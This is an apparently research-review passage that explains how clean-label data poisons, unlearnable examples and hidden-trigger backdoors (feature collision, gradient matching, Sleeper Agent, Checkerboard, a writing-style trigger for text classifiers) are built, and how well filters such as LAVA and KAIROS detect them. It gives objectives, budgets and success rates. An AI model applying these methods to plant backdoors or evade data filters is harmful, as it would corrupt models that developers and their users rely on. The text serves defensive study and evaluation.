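The usual explanation for why all these methods work is that the noise is a shortcut. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trace this explanation to Da Yu and colleagues (2022), who found that the noise is typically linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can predict an image's label from the noise alone.

A small example shows how a faint feature can displace a real one. Suppose a linear classifier has to tell frogs from trucks using two features. The real feature is +1 or −1 and points to the right answer for 90% of images (+1 for frogs, −1 for trucks). The faint feature is +0.1 or −0.1, and in clean images it is random. An attacker sets it to +0.1 in every training image of a frog and −0.1 in every training image of a truck. The classifier computes

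score = a × real feature + b × faint feature

and answers "frog" if the score is positive.

With clean training data, the loss is lowest when a is about 2.2 and b is 0, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. With the altered data, the real feature is still wrong for 10% of the training images, and only the faint feature can correct those errors, so training keeps increasing b. When b reaches 40, the faint feature moves every score up or down by 4, the best value of a has fallen to about 1.1, and the classifier gets every training image right. But in clean test images the faint feature is random. It still moves the score by 4, while the real feature moves it by only 1.1, so the faint feature always decides the answer and accuracy is 50%.

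In this example the classifier learns the real feature first. After one step of training from zero, the real feature has 80 times as much influence on the scores as the faint one. If the developer stopped training early, the classifier would still be 90% accurate, which matches what Huang and colleagues saw with random class-wise noise. But a tiny limit on each colour value still allows a strong overall pattern, because the attacker can put a faint signal in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If each one shifts by 8/255, the combined signal has almost four times the influence of the real feature after the first step. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the content of a real image is also spread over many values.

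To test whether networks classify images by the noise rather than the content, Liu and colleagues added noise from training images to unrelated test images. A network trained on autoregressive noise gave the label that belonged to the noise 99.5% of the time, and one trained on the linear noise Liu and colleagues designed did so 96% of the time.

### Objections to it

Zhu, Miao and colleagues object to explaining all unlearnable examples by linear shortcuts, for two reasons. First, some effective noise isn't linearly separable. They cite Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), who found that autoregressive noise is less linearly separable than clean CIFAR-10 images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues themselves found that error-maximising noise was about as poorly separable as clean images. Second, linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still get over 30% of clean images right, while deep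 networks can fall to 10%. If linear shortcuts were the cause, linear classifiers should be harmed at least as much as deep networks.

The first objection is convincing only against linear shortcuts. Autoregressive noise is the best counterexample to linear separability, yet networks followed it 99.5% of the time. A convolutional network can evidently learn a pattern easily even if a linear classifier can't use it. Error-maximising noise also predicts the training labels, through features taken from the wrong classes. However, the swapping test doesn't support the shortcut account for every method. With a variant of error-minimising noise designed to resist adversarial training, networks gave the noise's label to unrelated images only about 18% of the time.

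Zhu, Miao and colleagues propose an alternative based on mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another, which is zero if the two are independent. They estimate the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for the altered versions. The estimate was 0.71 for unaltered images and 0.67 for images with random noise, which barely harms accuracy. It was 0.64 for error-minimising noise, 0.59 for error-maximising noise and 0.56 for autoregressive noise. Across the methods they compared, larger falls in mutual information tended to go with larger falls in accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match).

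The drops in mutual information and accuracy match less well in size. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by about twice as much as random noise did, but it lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random noise. A correlation also can't show that low mutual information causes the drop in accuracy. A network that relies on the noise will produce different features for images with and without it, so this reliance could cause both drops.

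The idea also led to a stronger poison, which is better evidence for it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues prove that, if the features of each class roughly follow a bell curve, mutual information has an upper limit that falls as the features within a class bunch together. They then compute noise that makes the features of images in the same class more alike while keeping different classes apart. This noise gave the lowest mutual information of the methods they compared, 0.50, and reduced accuracy to 9.95%, no better than guessing.

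Their account also offers an explanation for the second objection. A linear classifier's features are just the colour values, so the budget directly limits how much they can change. In a deep network, each layer can amplify a small change. In their tests, deeper networks lost more accuracy and showed a larger fall in mutual information. A filter's extractor is also a network, so the defender's choice of extractor may affect how far the noise moves an image in feature space.

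Liu and colleagues propose a third explanation, that the noise makes deep networks behave more like linear classifiers and so limits what they can learn. To test this, they changed each test image in a single step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then measured how much accuracy fell. This attack works best on networks that behave nearly linearly. With half the training data altered by their method and a step of 1/255, accuracy fell by 44 percentage points, compared with 28 points for a network trained only on the clean images. Seven other kinds of noise also made networks more vulnerable. These results are weak evidence for linear behaviour, because a network that depends on faint patterns would be easy to fool with faint patterns even if it were far from linear.

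### Adversarial training

If the noise works because the model relies on faint patterns, adversarial training should help, because it trains the model not to rely on them. At every step, the developer alters the training images within a small limit to raise the model's loss, then trains on the altered images so that small changes no longer affect the model's answer. This restored accuracy to about 85% on the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, and to 83% on the class-targeted noise of Fowl and colleagues. But adversarial training takes much more computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76% to 48% on ImageNet.

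*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposes noise designed to withstand adversarial training. Adversarial training defeats ordinary error-minimising noise because small extra changes can still raise the loss on the altered images, so the model can still learn from them. The robust version therefore minimises the loss *after* an adversary has raised it, which adds a maximisation inside the two minimisations. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it held accuracy to 29% when the developer's adversarial training used a budget of 2/255. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 83%, slightly higher than the 81% that adversarial training reached on clean data. Computing the noise took 15 hours.

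### Models that are already trained

Most of these experiments train a model from random weights, but developers often fine-tune a model already trained on a large dataset, using their own data. To test unlearnable examples in this setting, Li, Xu and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on altered CIFAR-10 images.

The older methods mostly failed against pretrained networks. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 62% accuracy with error-minimising noise and 74% with the robust version, compared with 84% on clean data. The same network trained from scratch reached about 16% and 15%. The most effective older method reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 23%, but the larger ResNet-50 still reached 71%. Computing error-minimising noise on a pretrained surrogate hardly helped, as accuracy was still 60%.

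Li, Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained network needs the shortcut less because it already has features that connect an image's content to its label. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one at a time, accuracy on clean images fell steadily. In the frog and truck example, a pretrained network would start with a large weight on the real feature.

The result may depend on the low learning rate used in fine-tuning, which probably kept the pretrained network close to its original weights. The network reached only 84% accuracy even on clean data, about ten points less than networks trained from scratch in the older papers. The noise might have more effect under more aggressive training.

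Their remedy is a method called BAIT, which trains the noise to overrule the content of the image. It uses one pattern per class and repeats two steps on a pretrained surrogate:

1. Update a copy of the surrogate on images that carry their own class's pattern, with the correct labels. This imitates what the developer will do.
2. Put the pattern of a different class on each image, for example the truck pattern on a frog, and adjust the pattern so that the updated copy answers "truck".

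The wrong classes become harder over three stages. The first uses the class the surrogate most easily confuses with the correct one, the second picks classes at random, and the last uses the class the surrogate rates least likely. The pretrained ResNet-18 got 14% of clean CIFAR-10 images right with all three stages and 24% with only the first. BAIT also held accuracy to 14% on photographs of house numbers. It was less effective when Li, Xu and colleagues computed the noise on CIFAR-10 and applied it to a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers. Accuracy there was 25%, still well below the 44% for error-minimising noise.

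BAIT may be easier for a distance-based filter to detect than the older noise. If a pattern can make a pretrained network classify a picture of a frog as a truck, it should move the picture a long way in that network's feature space. A filter using similar features might then place the altered frog pictures far from the trusted ones. Li, Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

### When only part of the data is altered

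Pretrained models, like those trained from scratch, lose little accuracy to unlearnable examples as long as they also have enough clean training data. The table gives the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images as the altered share of the training data grows. The second column gives its accuracy if the developer discards the altered images.

| Share altered | Clean images only | With error-minimising images | With BAIT images |
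|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| 80% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 67.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| 100% | – | 61.8% | 14.4% |

With BAIT, accuracy is 72% when a tenth of the data is clean and 14% when none is. The third column shows that images with error-minimising noise help a pretrained model. When 90% of the images were altered, including the altered ones raised accuracy by almost ten points.

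Models trained from scratch gain less from altered images. Fowl and colleagues found that with 10% clean data, adding the altered 90% raised accuracy from 82% to 85%, while with 50% clean data, adding the altered half made no real difference. Liu and colleagues estimate that adding 45,000 altered images to 5,000 clean ones improved accuracy less than another 5,000 clean ones would have.

Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let α be the share of altered data. A training step moves the model's weights along a mixture of two directions, the one that reduces the loss on the altered images (with weight α) and the one that reduces the loss on the clean images (with weight 1 − α). If these directions are at right angles, moving along one has no effect on the other loss, and

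change in clean loss = −(learning rate) × (1 − α) × (size of the clean gradient)²

The model then learns from the clean images as if the altered ones weren't there, only more slowly. To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues trained networks on altered data and measured the angle. After ten passes through the data, it was close to 90 degrees for all eight kinds of noise they tested. In the first pass or two, however, altered and clean images pushed the model in almost the same direction for several kinds of noise, including autoregressive and error-maximising noise. The assumption is therefore wrong at the start of training, which may explain the small gains.

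The damage also stays within the altered classes. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird images in CIFAR-10, the model misclassified clean birds but did about as well as before on the other classes.

A developer with plenty of clean data therefore loses little accuracy by missing some unlearnable examples. Missing them matters more when the developer is paying for data. A supplier could sell images that are almost useless for training from scratch, and a valuation method based on resemblance to a trusted set might price them as if they were clean.

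## How clean-label targeted and backdoor poisons are made

Targeted and backdoor attacks use far fewer altered images than unlearnable examples do, so each altered image has to influence the model more than an ordinary image does. Some attacks make the altered images imitate the features or gradient of the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Others put a trigger in the training images and make the model depend on it.

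### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed an attack known as feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify one particular test photograph of an airplane as a frog. They start with an ordinary photograph of a frog, the base image, and look for an altered version that minimises

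(feature distance to the airplane)² + β × (pixel distance to the base image)²

The features are the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. The pixel term keeps the picture looking like a frog, so that a person would still label it "frog", while the feature term moves its features toward the airplane's. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker alternates between changing the picture slightly to bring its features closer to the airplane's and averaging it with the base image to pull the pixels back.

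Suppose a developer then retrains only the final layer of this network. One of the training images has the features of an airplane and the label "frog". The final layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space, and training turns that boundary until the poisoned image is on the frog side. The attacker's airplane has almost the same features, so it falls on the frog side too, even though it was never in the training set.

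A small example shows why other images needn't be affected. Ordinary airplanes have the features (−1, 0), ordinary frogs (1, 0), and the attacker's airplane (−0.5, 2). The classifier computes

score = first feature + b × second feature

and answers "frog" if the score is positive. With clean data, b is 0 and the attacker's airplane scores −0.5. If a poisoned frog has the same features as that airplane, the classifier can fit it only by raising b above 0.25, which turns the boundary by at least 14 degrees. The attacker's airplane now gets a positive score. Ordinary airplanes still score −1, because their second feature is zero.

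Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only its final layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different test image, and the attack succeeded every time with one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees. The attack still worked every time when no colour value could change by more than 2.

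These conditions favoured the attacker. The final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attacker also had the exact network that the developer used as a feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this reliance on the exact network by computing the poison on several networks at once, rescaling the feature distances so that no single network dominates.

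Feature collision is much less effective if the developer trains every layer. When Shafahi and colleagues tried the attack this way on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned frog, the decision boundary barely moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed until the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again, while the airplane kept its own features.

The solution was to use about 50 different base images and blend the test image faintly into each one, so that the network can't easily learn to separate the poisons from the test image. Training then pulls the test image towards the wrong class along with the poisons. With 50 poisons and a blend of 30%, the attack caused the model to classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It caused the model to classify randomly chosen airplanes as frogs 53% of the time, and 70% for the airplanes it had classified with the least confidence.

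Just and colleagues used the same kind of blending for the doctored frog images in their LAVA test. A 30% blend can change a colour value by up to 76, almost ten times the usual limit of 8, so those images are a poor test of whether LAVA can detect nearly invisible changes.

Even without blending, feature collision leaves a trace that a filter could look for. In a network that hasn't been trained on the poison, the image labelled "frog" has features like an airplane's. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) notes that the features change noticeably although the picture still looks like a frog, and proposes a defence that checks whether an image fits in with its neighbours in feature space.

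### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, designed a targeted attack for models trained from scratch. The simplest way to get the airplane classified as a frog would be to add it to the training set with the label "frog". This mislabelled image would influence the model only through its gradient, which determines how the weights change to fit it. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabelled image, but they can alter correctly labelled frogs so that their combined gradient points the same way. Using a network already trained on clean data, the attacker minimises

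1 − cos(angle between the gradient of the mislabelled airplane and the combined gradient of the poisoned frogs)

while keeping every colour value within the budget.

The attacker's loss is low when the model calls the airplane a frog. After one small training step on the poisoned frogs,

change in attacker's loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (size of attacker's gradient) × (size of poison gradient) × cos(angle)

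The step lowers the attacker's loss at any angle below 90 degrees. At 90 degrees it has no effect, and Liu and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why unlearnable examples don't disturb learning from clean images.

The attacker computes the angle between the gradients for one set of weights, but the developer's model starts from random weights and goes through many others. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack makes progress as long as the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. The attacker can't guarantee this alignment, but in a poisoned training run that Geiping and colleagues measured, the average gradient stayed aligned with the attacker's throughout. When they trained on clean data, it soon pointed the other way.

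The attack succeeded 91% of the time when it matched only the direction of the gradients, compared with 61% when it also matched their size, probably because gradients vary so much in size during training. Random cropping and flipping of the training images, which most developers use anyway, reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 33%. Applying the same random changes while computing the poison raised it to 91%.

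Geiping and colleagues also compared gradient matching with feature collision on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with a budget of 8/255 and one image in 2,000 poisoned. Computing the poison took under four hours on a graphics card and used a network anyone can download.

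The attack is less reliable when the attacker guesses the wrong kind of model. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, poisons computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against the same design but only 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design. Computing the poison on a mix of three designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. When Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's automated training service, the attack fully succeeded in one run out of five, even with a larger budget of 32/255.

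The objective has no term for features, but the poisoned images seem to stay near their own class. With 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an outlier filter that removed 500 images caught 248 poisons, while random removal would have caught 200. Geiping and colleagues explain this with a plot showing that poisoned and clean images have similar distances to the centre of their class. But the features in that plot come from the victim's model, which had trained on the poisons and learned to put them in their labelled class. A filter like LAVA, with an extractor trained only on trusted images, might measure larger distances.

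### Backdoors that keep the trigger out of the training data

Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single target image with many images of one class, each carrying a small coloured patch, and matches the average gradient that would make the model misclassify them. To make the model classify dogs with the patch as cats, for example, the attacker alters only pictures of cats. The patch never appears in the training data, so searching the data for a repeated pattern wouldn't find it.

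The basic version had a success rate of 34% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255. Poisoning the images with the largest gradients, which influence training the most, raised the rate to about 60%. So did retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data four times while computing the poison, so that the surrogate behaved more like the developer's model. Using both additions raised the rate to 85%.

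The attack's success rate depends strongly on how much the attacker can change. It was 25% with 50 poisoned images, 50% with 100, and 85% with 500. Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the rate for 500 images to 37%. The rate also fell to around 30% when the attacker computed the poison on a single ResNet-18 and the developer used a different model design.

A trigger can also be a real object. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tried to make a face-recognition model mistake one person for another whenever the first wore sunglasses. They poisoned 5% of the second person's photographs, none of which showed the sunglasses, and fine-tuned a pretrained model. With a budget of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 85% to 99% of the time for five pairs of people. Feature matching worked well for only one pair, and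 in that pair the second person may already have worn glasses like the trigger, since the success rate was 26% even with no trigger images added. With a tennis ball as the trigger for pictures of cats, the success rate was only 5% to 13%.

Dao and colleagues conclude that the noise puts features of the first person wearing sunglasses into photographs of the second. If so, a filter that measures features might detect the poison even though the sunglasses are never visible.

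### Why models ignore a trigger on a correctly labelled image

An attacker may prefer to put the trigger into the training images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) first checked how easily a developer could find such images if their labels were wrong. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then measured its loss on a CIFAR-10 training set that included 100 images stamped with the trigger and relabelled. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would usually include one or none. The filter missed about 80 of the 100, but anyone looking through those 300 images would see pictures with the same pattern in the corner and obviously wrong labels.

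Correct labels remove this clue but make the attack far weaker. When Tsipras and colleagues stamped the trigger only on correctly labelled images, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten classes, even when they stamped a quarter of the images in the class. As with BadNets, the model could recognise the images from their content and ignore the trigger.

Tsipras and colleagues solve this by making the picture's content harder to use. Before adding the trigger, they alter each picture to raise the loss of a separately trained network. This makes the bird harder to recognise, so the trigger becomes the easiest way to predict the label. Fowl and colleagues use a similar procedure for error-maximising noise, but in their case the model learns the noise itself. Tsipras and colleagues limit the total size of the noise, which would come to about 5/255 per colour value if spread evenly,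 but individual values can change by more.

They also tried using a generative adversarial network, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, to move each image part of the way towards another class. This worked less well, perhaps because the results were blurry. The results with Gaussian noise fit that explanation, since a little noise helped the attack but a lot made it ineffective. If a picture has hardly any content left, the model only has to learn that the trigger means "bird" when there is nothing else to go on, whereas an attacker needs the trigger to override a clear picture of something else.

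With the loss-raising noise, stamping the trigger on 75 images (0.15% of CIFAR-10) made the attack succeed more than 50% of the time for half the classes. The model's loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, which shows that it depended on the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues stamped every training image in a class, the model misclassified all clean test images of that class, much as if the training images had been made unlearnable.

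The trigger in these tests was a plainly visible black-and-white pattern. A faint version, which changed the corner pixels by only 16/255, needed at least 300 poisoned images. Switching to the full-strength pattern at test time raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100% for any class where the faint one reached 20%. But Souri and colleagues got only 4% success from this method when they limited the whole change to 16/255, so the method may depend on changes that a careful inspector could notice.

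### Choosing images that are already hard

In *Wicked Oddities*, Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (2025) choose carefully which images get the trigger and otherwise leave their content unchanged. They observe that dirty-label attacks work well because a ship labelled "bird" has none of the usual features of a bird. The closest correctly labelled equivalent is an unusual bird. They tested this by adding a trigger of faint sinusoidal stripes, called SIG, to a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class. The harder the images they chose, the better the attack worked.

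Finding hard images usually requires training a model on the whole dataset. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies one class, such as the plants of one region, and sees no others. This attacker can run their images through a public pretrained network, measure how far each one lies from the rest of its class, and add the trigger to the farthest ones. In one CIFAR-10 class, these distances had a correlation of 0.5 with a difficulty measure that requires training on the whole dataset.

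This method picks images that a distance-based filter is likely to flag even before the attacker changes them. But ordinary datasets also contain unusual birds, which may be worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who discarded 20% to 30% of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy by keeping the hard images. A developer who removes everything unusual to stop such an attack may therefore lose some of the most useful data.

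### Stronger triggers and what the attacker must know

*Narcissus* strengthens the trigger instead of weakening the image content. The trigger raises a surrogate model's confidence in the target class. It is similar to class-wise error-minimising noise, but the attacker adds it to only a few images. If the pattern resembles the features networks use to recognise birds, training can lead a model to learn it even from clear pictures of birds. Adding the same pattern to a picture of a truck at test time can then make the model classify it as a bird. The attacker needs a surrogate model and images of the target class, but Nguyen and colleagues note that data from outside the developer's dataset can stand in for the other classes.

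Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, compute a trigger without a surrogate or any images. They look for the pattern that stands out most from the natural variation between images, which they measure as

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance of natural images, which describes how pixel values vary together. The result is large if the pattern changes images in a way that they rarely differ naturally. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues rely on a general fact about photographs, that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Apart from constants, the quantity to maximise then becomes

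(sum of squared pattern values) + (weighted sum of squared differences between neighbouring values)

Each pattern value lies between −1 and 1, so no squared value can exceed 1 and no squared difference can exceed 4. A checkerboard that alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel reaches both limits everywhere, so no other pattern can exceed it on either measure.

The derivation shows that the checkerboard stands out under these assumptions, but not that a network will learn it. Yang and colleagues test that separately by experiment. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images with a budget of 10/255 gave success rates of up to 96%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, 520 poisoned images with a budget of 16/255 gave a success rate of over 83%. Those 520 images are only 0.4% of the dataset but roughly 40% of the target class, so the attacker has to supply a large part of that class.

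The table shows how much the attacks differ in what they require. The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Rates for the targeted attacks are measured over trials with one chosen image, while rates for the backdoors are measured over test images with the trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker computes the poison with | Poisoned images | Largest change | Success rate |
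|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, final layer retrained | The developer's feature extractor | 1 of 1,801 | 2/255 | 100% |
| Feature collision with blending, all layers retrained | The network the developer starts from | 50 | 30% blend | about 60% |
| Gradient matching, targeted | A trained network of the same design | 500 of 50,000 | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient matching, hidden trigger | A network of the same design, retrained on the poison | 500 of 50,000 | 16/255 | 85% |
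| Content made harder, visible trigger | A separately trained network | 75 of 50,000 | Full-strength corner pattern | over 50% for half the classes |
| Checkerboard | Nothing | 20 of 50,000 | 10/255 | up to 96% |

### Writing style as a trigger

In text, the simplest trigger is a rare word or phrase, but a reader or a word search can find it. A style trigger is spread over the whole text. For example, an attacker could use a language model to rewrite some positive film reviews in the style of the King James Bible. The reviews needn't have any particular word in common, but a classifier trained on them can learn to associate archaic English with the label "positive". The attacker can then rewrite a negative review in the same style so that the classifier labels it positive.

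This is a clean-label attack if the attacker rewrites only positive reviews and preserves their meaning, because the labels remain correct. Rewriting negative reviews and relabeling them as positive is an ordinary dirty-label attack with a less obvious trigger. The clean-label version should have the same difficulty as with images, because a model can already predict the label of an enthusiastic review without using the style, so lukewarm reviews would probably make better poisons.

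### Which kinds of similarity the attacks enforce

Most of these attacks keep a poisoned image's pixels close to the original's, but they differ much more in how they change its features.

| Attack | Close to the original in pixels? | Close to its own class in features? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Yes, through the pixel term or a budget (less so with blending) | No, it pulls the image towards one of another class |
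| Gradient matching | Yes, through the budget | Left free |
| Content made harder | Partly, since it limits the noise but adds a trigger that may be visible | No, it makes a network less sure of the correct class |
| Choice of hard images | Depends on the trigger | No, it picks images far from the rest of their class |
| *Narcissus* | Yes, through the budget | Not required, but greater confidence in the correct class may bring it closer |
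| Checkerboard | Yes, through the budget | Left free |
| Clean-label style trigger | Doesn't apply, since the wording changes and the meaning stays | Left free |

None of the attacks optimizes for a good quality score. Their objectives don't include a trusted set or a filter, so if a poison gets past LAVA or KAIROS, that is a side effect of how the attacker made it.

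## Tests of distance-based scores on clean-looking poisons

Researchers have tested LAVA, SAVA and KAIROS on clean-label poisons, but mostly on feature collision, which alters a picture of a frog so that its features resemble those of one chosen cat. A distance-based score should detect this attack more easily than most, because it moves an image's features out of its own class. The papers that introduced the three methods don't test them on unlearnable examples or *Narcissus*, the two attacks behind the warning about LAVA.

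### LAVA on stamped squares and doctored frogs

The table compares three of the tests by Just and colleagues with what random removal would achieve.

| Poison | Labels | Images removed | Poisons among them | Expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square stamped on CIFAR-10 images | Changed | 10,000 of 50,000 | At least 2,000 of 2,500 | 500 |
| Hello Kitty picture blended into traffic signs | Changed | 5,000 of 35,888 | All 1,764 | 246 |
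| Cat blended into frogs | Correct | 11,000 of 50,000 | 40 of 50 | 11 |

Just and colleagues report a detection rate of 80% for the frogs after removing 11,000 images. They define this rate as the share of removed images that are bad, but that would mean 8,800 bad images, and there were only 50 poisons. They must have meant the share of all poisons found, which is 40 of the 50 doctored frogs.

Only 0.36% of the removed images, or one in 275, were therefore poisoned. The developer loses 10,960 clean images, more than a fifth of the dataset, and ten poisoned frog images remain. If the developer knew that the poison was among the frogs, deleting the whole class would remove all 50 poisoned images and only 4,950 clean ones.

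The ranking itself was much better than chance, as the following formula shows:

precision = (share of poisons found / share of data removed) × poison's share of the data

For the frogs this is (0.8 / 0.22) × 0.1%. The ratio in brackets is 3.6, compared with about 4 for the stamped squares. LAVA therefore ranked the doctored frogs nearly as well as the relabelled squares, and its precision was much lower on the frogs mainly because they were 50 times rarer. Any filter with a similar ranking will have low precision against clean-label attacks that need only a few images.

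The other methods did worse on the frogs. The best of them must have removed around 27,500 images, more than half the dataset, to find the same 40 poisons, since LAVA needed to remove about 60% fewer. Removing that many images at random would have found 27 or 28 of the poisons.

It's less clear whether the filtering stopped the attack. After images were removed by LAVA's ranking, the model's confidence that the chosen cat was a frog fell below 40%. With ten classes, that can still be the highest score, in which case the attack succeeds. Just and colleagues also report this result for only one cat, and the success of feature collision varies a lot between target images. The result for the stamped squares is clearer. Removing images by LAVA's ranking weakened the backdoor early on, while the other methods had no effect until they had removed over 13,000 images.

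Nobody had designed the frog images to get past LAVA, and blending can change an image far more than the usual perturbation budget allows. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether LAVA would catch a careful clean-label poison.

### Feature collision on a larger scale

Kessler and colleagues used a more careful version of the attack. They changed pictures of frogs by gradient descent until a pretrained ResNet-18 gave them nearly the same features as one cat image from the test set. They then measured what share of the poisons fell in the lowest-valued quarter of the training set. A random quarter would contain 25% of them on average. SAVA kept a high detection rate as the dataset grew to the full 50,000 images. KNN-Shapley and three methods that use trained models performed poorly.

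The attack was also far larger than a real attacker would need. Kessler and colleagues report poisoning 10% of the data, all of it frog images. Frogs make up 10% of CIFAR-10, so they altered every frog image in the training set, unless they meant 10% of the frogs.

Altering a whole class gives LAVA and SAVA an extra signal. Both methods represent a label such as "frog" by the training images that carry it, so altering a few of those images barely changes the label distance. If a share q of the class moves a distance D, the label distance changes by at most q × D. That limit is 1% of D when 50 images in a class of 5,000 are altered. When every image is altered, the label distance can change by the full D, and the label term, which normally can't detect correctly labelled poisons, then increases the measured distance for the whole class.

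The choice of features also helped SAVA. Kessler and colleagues gave it features from a pretrained ResNet-18, the same kind of network they had used to compute the poison, so it measured distances in features where the altered frogs were designed to look like a cat. A filter with a different extractor might have measured a smaller change.

KNN-Shapley also used ResNet-18 features, so its poor result needs another explanation. The poisons all cluster around one cat, and few trusted images are likely to lie close to it. KNN-Shapley gives an image a clearly negative value when it is among the nearest neighbours of trusted images with other labels. An image that ranks far down the list of neighbours gets a value close to zero, whatever its label. KNN-Shapley may therefore miss a tight group of poisons far from most trusted images, which a method that penalises distance itself would find.

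### LAVA compared with KAIROS

Zhu and colleagues compared LAVA, KNN-Shapley, KAIROS and two other methods on four kinds of malicious data, with 10,000 training examples and 300 trusted ones. They give the results as curves without exact figures:

| Malicious data | Share of training set | Result for LAVA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (stamped pattern on images) | 3% | Much worse than KAIROS |
| Feature collision on images | 3% | Slightly better than KAIROS at first |
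| Writing-style trigger in news articles | 10% | Much worse than KAIROS |
| "LISA" data for fine-tuning language models | 10% | About the same as KAIROS |

KNN-Shapley was less effective than KAIROS on all four.

The BadNets result is surprising because BadNets uses a stamped pattern, which LAVA detected well in its own paper. The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the trusted set, which was 10,000 images in the LAVA paper and 300 in this test. In the LAVA paper, an extractor trained on 500 trusted images classified only about a quarter of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and poor features make both feature and label distances unreliable. LAVA's weakness in this test may therefore have little to do with the trigger.

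LAVA's small early lead on feature collision, like the results from the other two papers, suggests that distances between features can reveal an image that an attacker has moved towards another class.

The style trigger comes closest to the poisons in the warning, because Zhu and colleagues describe it as a clean-label attack with no telltale words. LAVA did badly on it, but KAIROS did well, so at least one distance-based score can detect it. KAIROS subtracts an example's average similarity to the rest of the training set from its score. If 1,000 of the 10,000 articles share a style that is rare in the trusted set, their similarity to each other lowers their scores. The gap between clean and poisoned scores is roughly proportional to the poison's share, so it would shrink if the attacker rewrote fewer articles. The smallest share in these tests was 3%, which is 60 times the share of images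 that *Narcissus* alters.

The LISA data are harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues describe LISA as an attack on the data used to fine-tune language models, but the paper they cite, *Lisa* (2024) by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, proposes a defence, which its full title describes as "lazy safety alignment" against a "harmful fine-tuning attack". The injected examples are therefore probably the harmful requests and answers that such a defence has to withstand. If so, they would differ from news articles in both subject and form, and a good result on them would not be evidence that LAVA or KAIROS can find clean-looking poisons.

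### An attack that hides values

An attacker can also do damage without changing any values. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can only hide entries in a table of numbers. An attacker could be limited in this way when suppliers sign each value cryptographically, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The attacker wants an analyst to conclude that an important variable has no effect.

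In a small example with two variables, the attacker hides one variable's value in 8.4% of the rows. The analyst fills the gaps with the average of the remaining values, a common method called mean imputation. The fitted model's accuracy falls only from 83.6% to 83.1%, but the variable's p-value rises to 0.69, well above the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if the variable had no effect.

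Koyuncu and colleagues tested two data-valuation methods as defences. The analyst filled the gaps, scored the rows, dropped those with the lowest values and fitted the model again. Each method faced a different dataset:

- **KNN-Shapley** scored data on Californian house prices, where the attack had hidden 40% of the income values. Income became significant again after the analyst dropped 30% of the rows.
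- **LAVA** scored data on wine quality, where the attacker wanted to hide the effect of alcohol. The p-value was still about 0.1 after the analyst dropped half the rows.

By the paper's own standard, the KNN-Shapley result contradicts the introduction, which calls these defences ineffective. But the recovery was only partial. In the housing test, the estimated coefficients were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. The two results don't show which method is better, because the datasets and amounts of hidden data differed.

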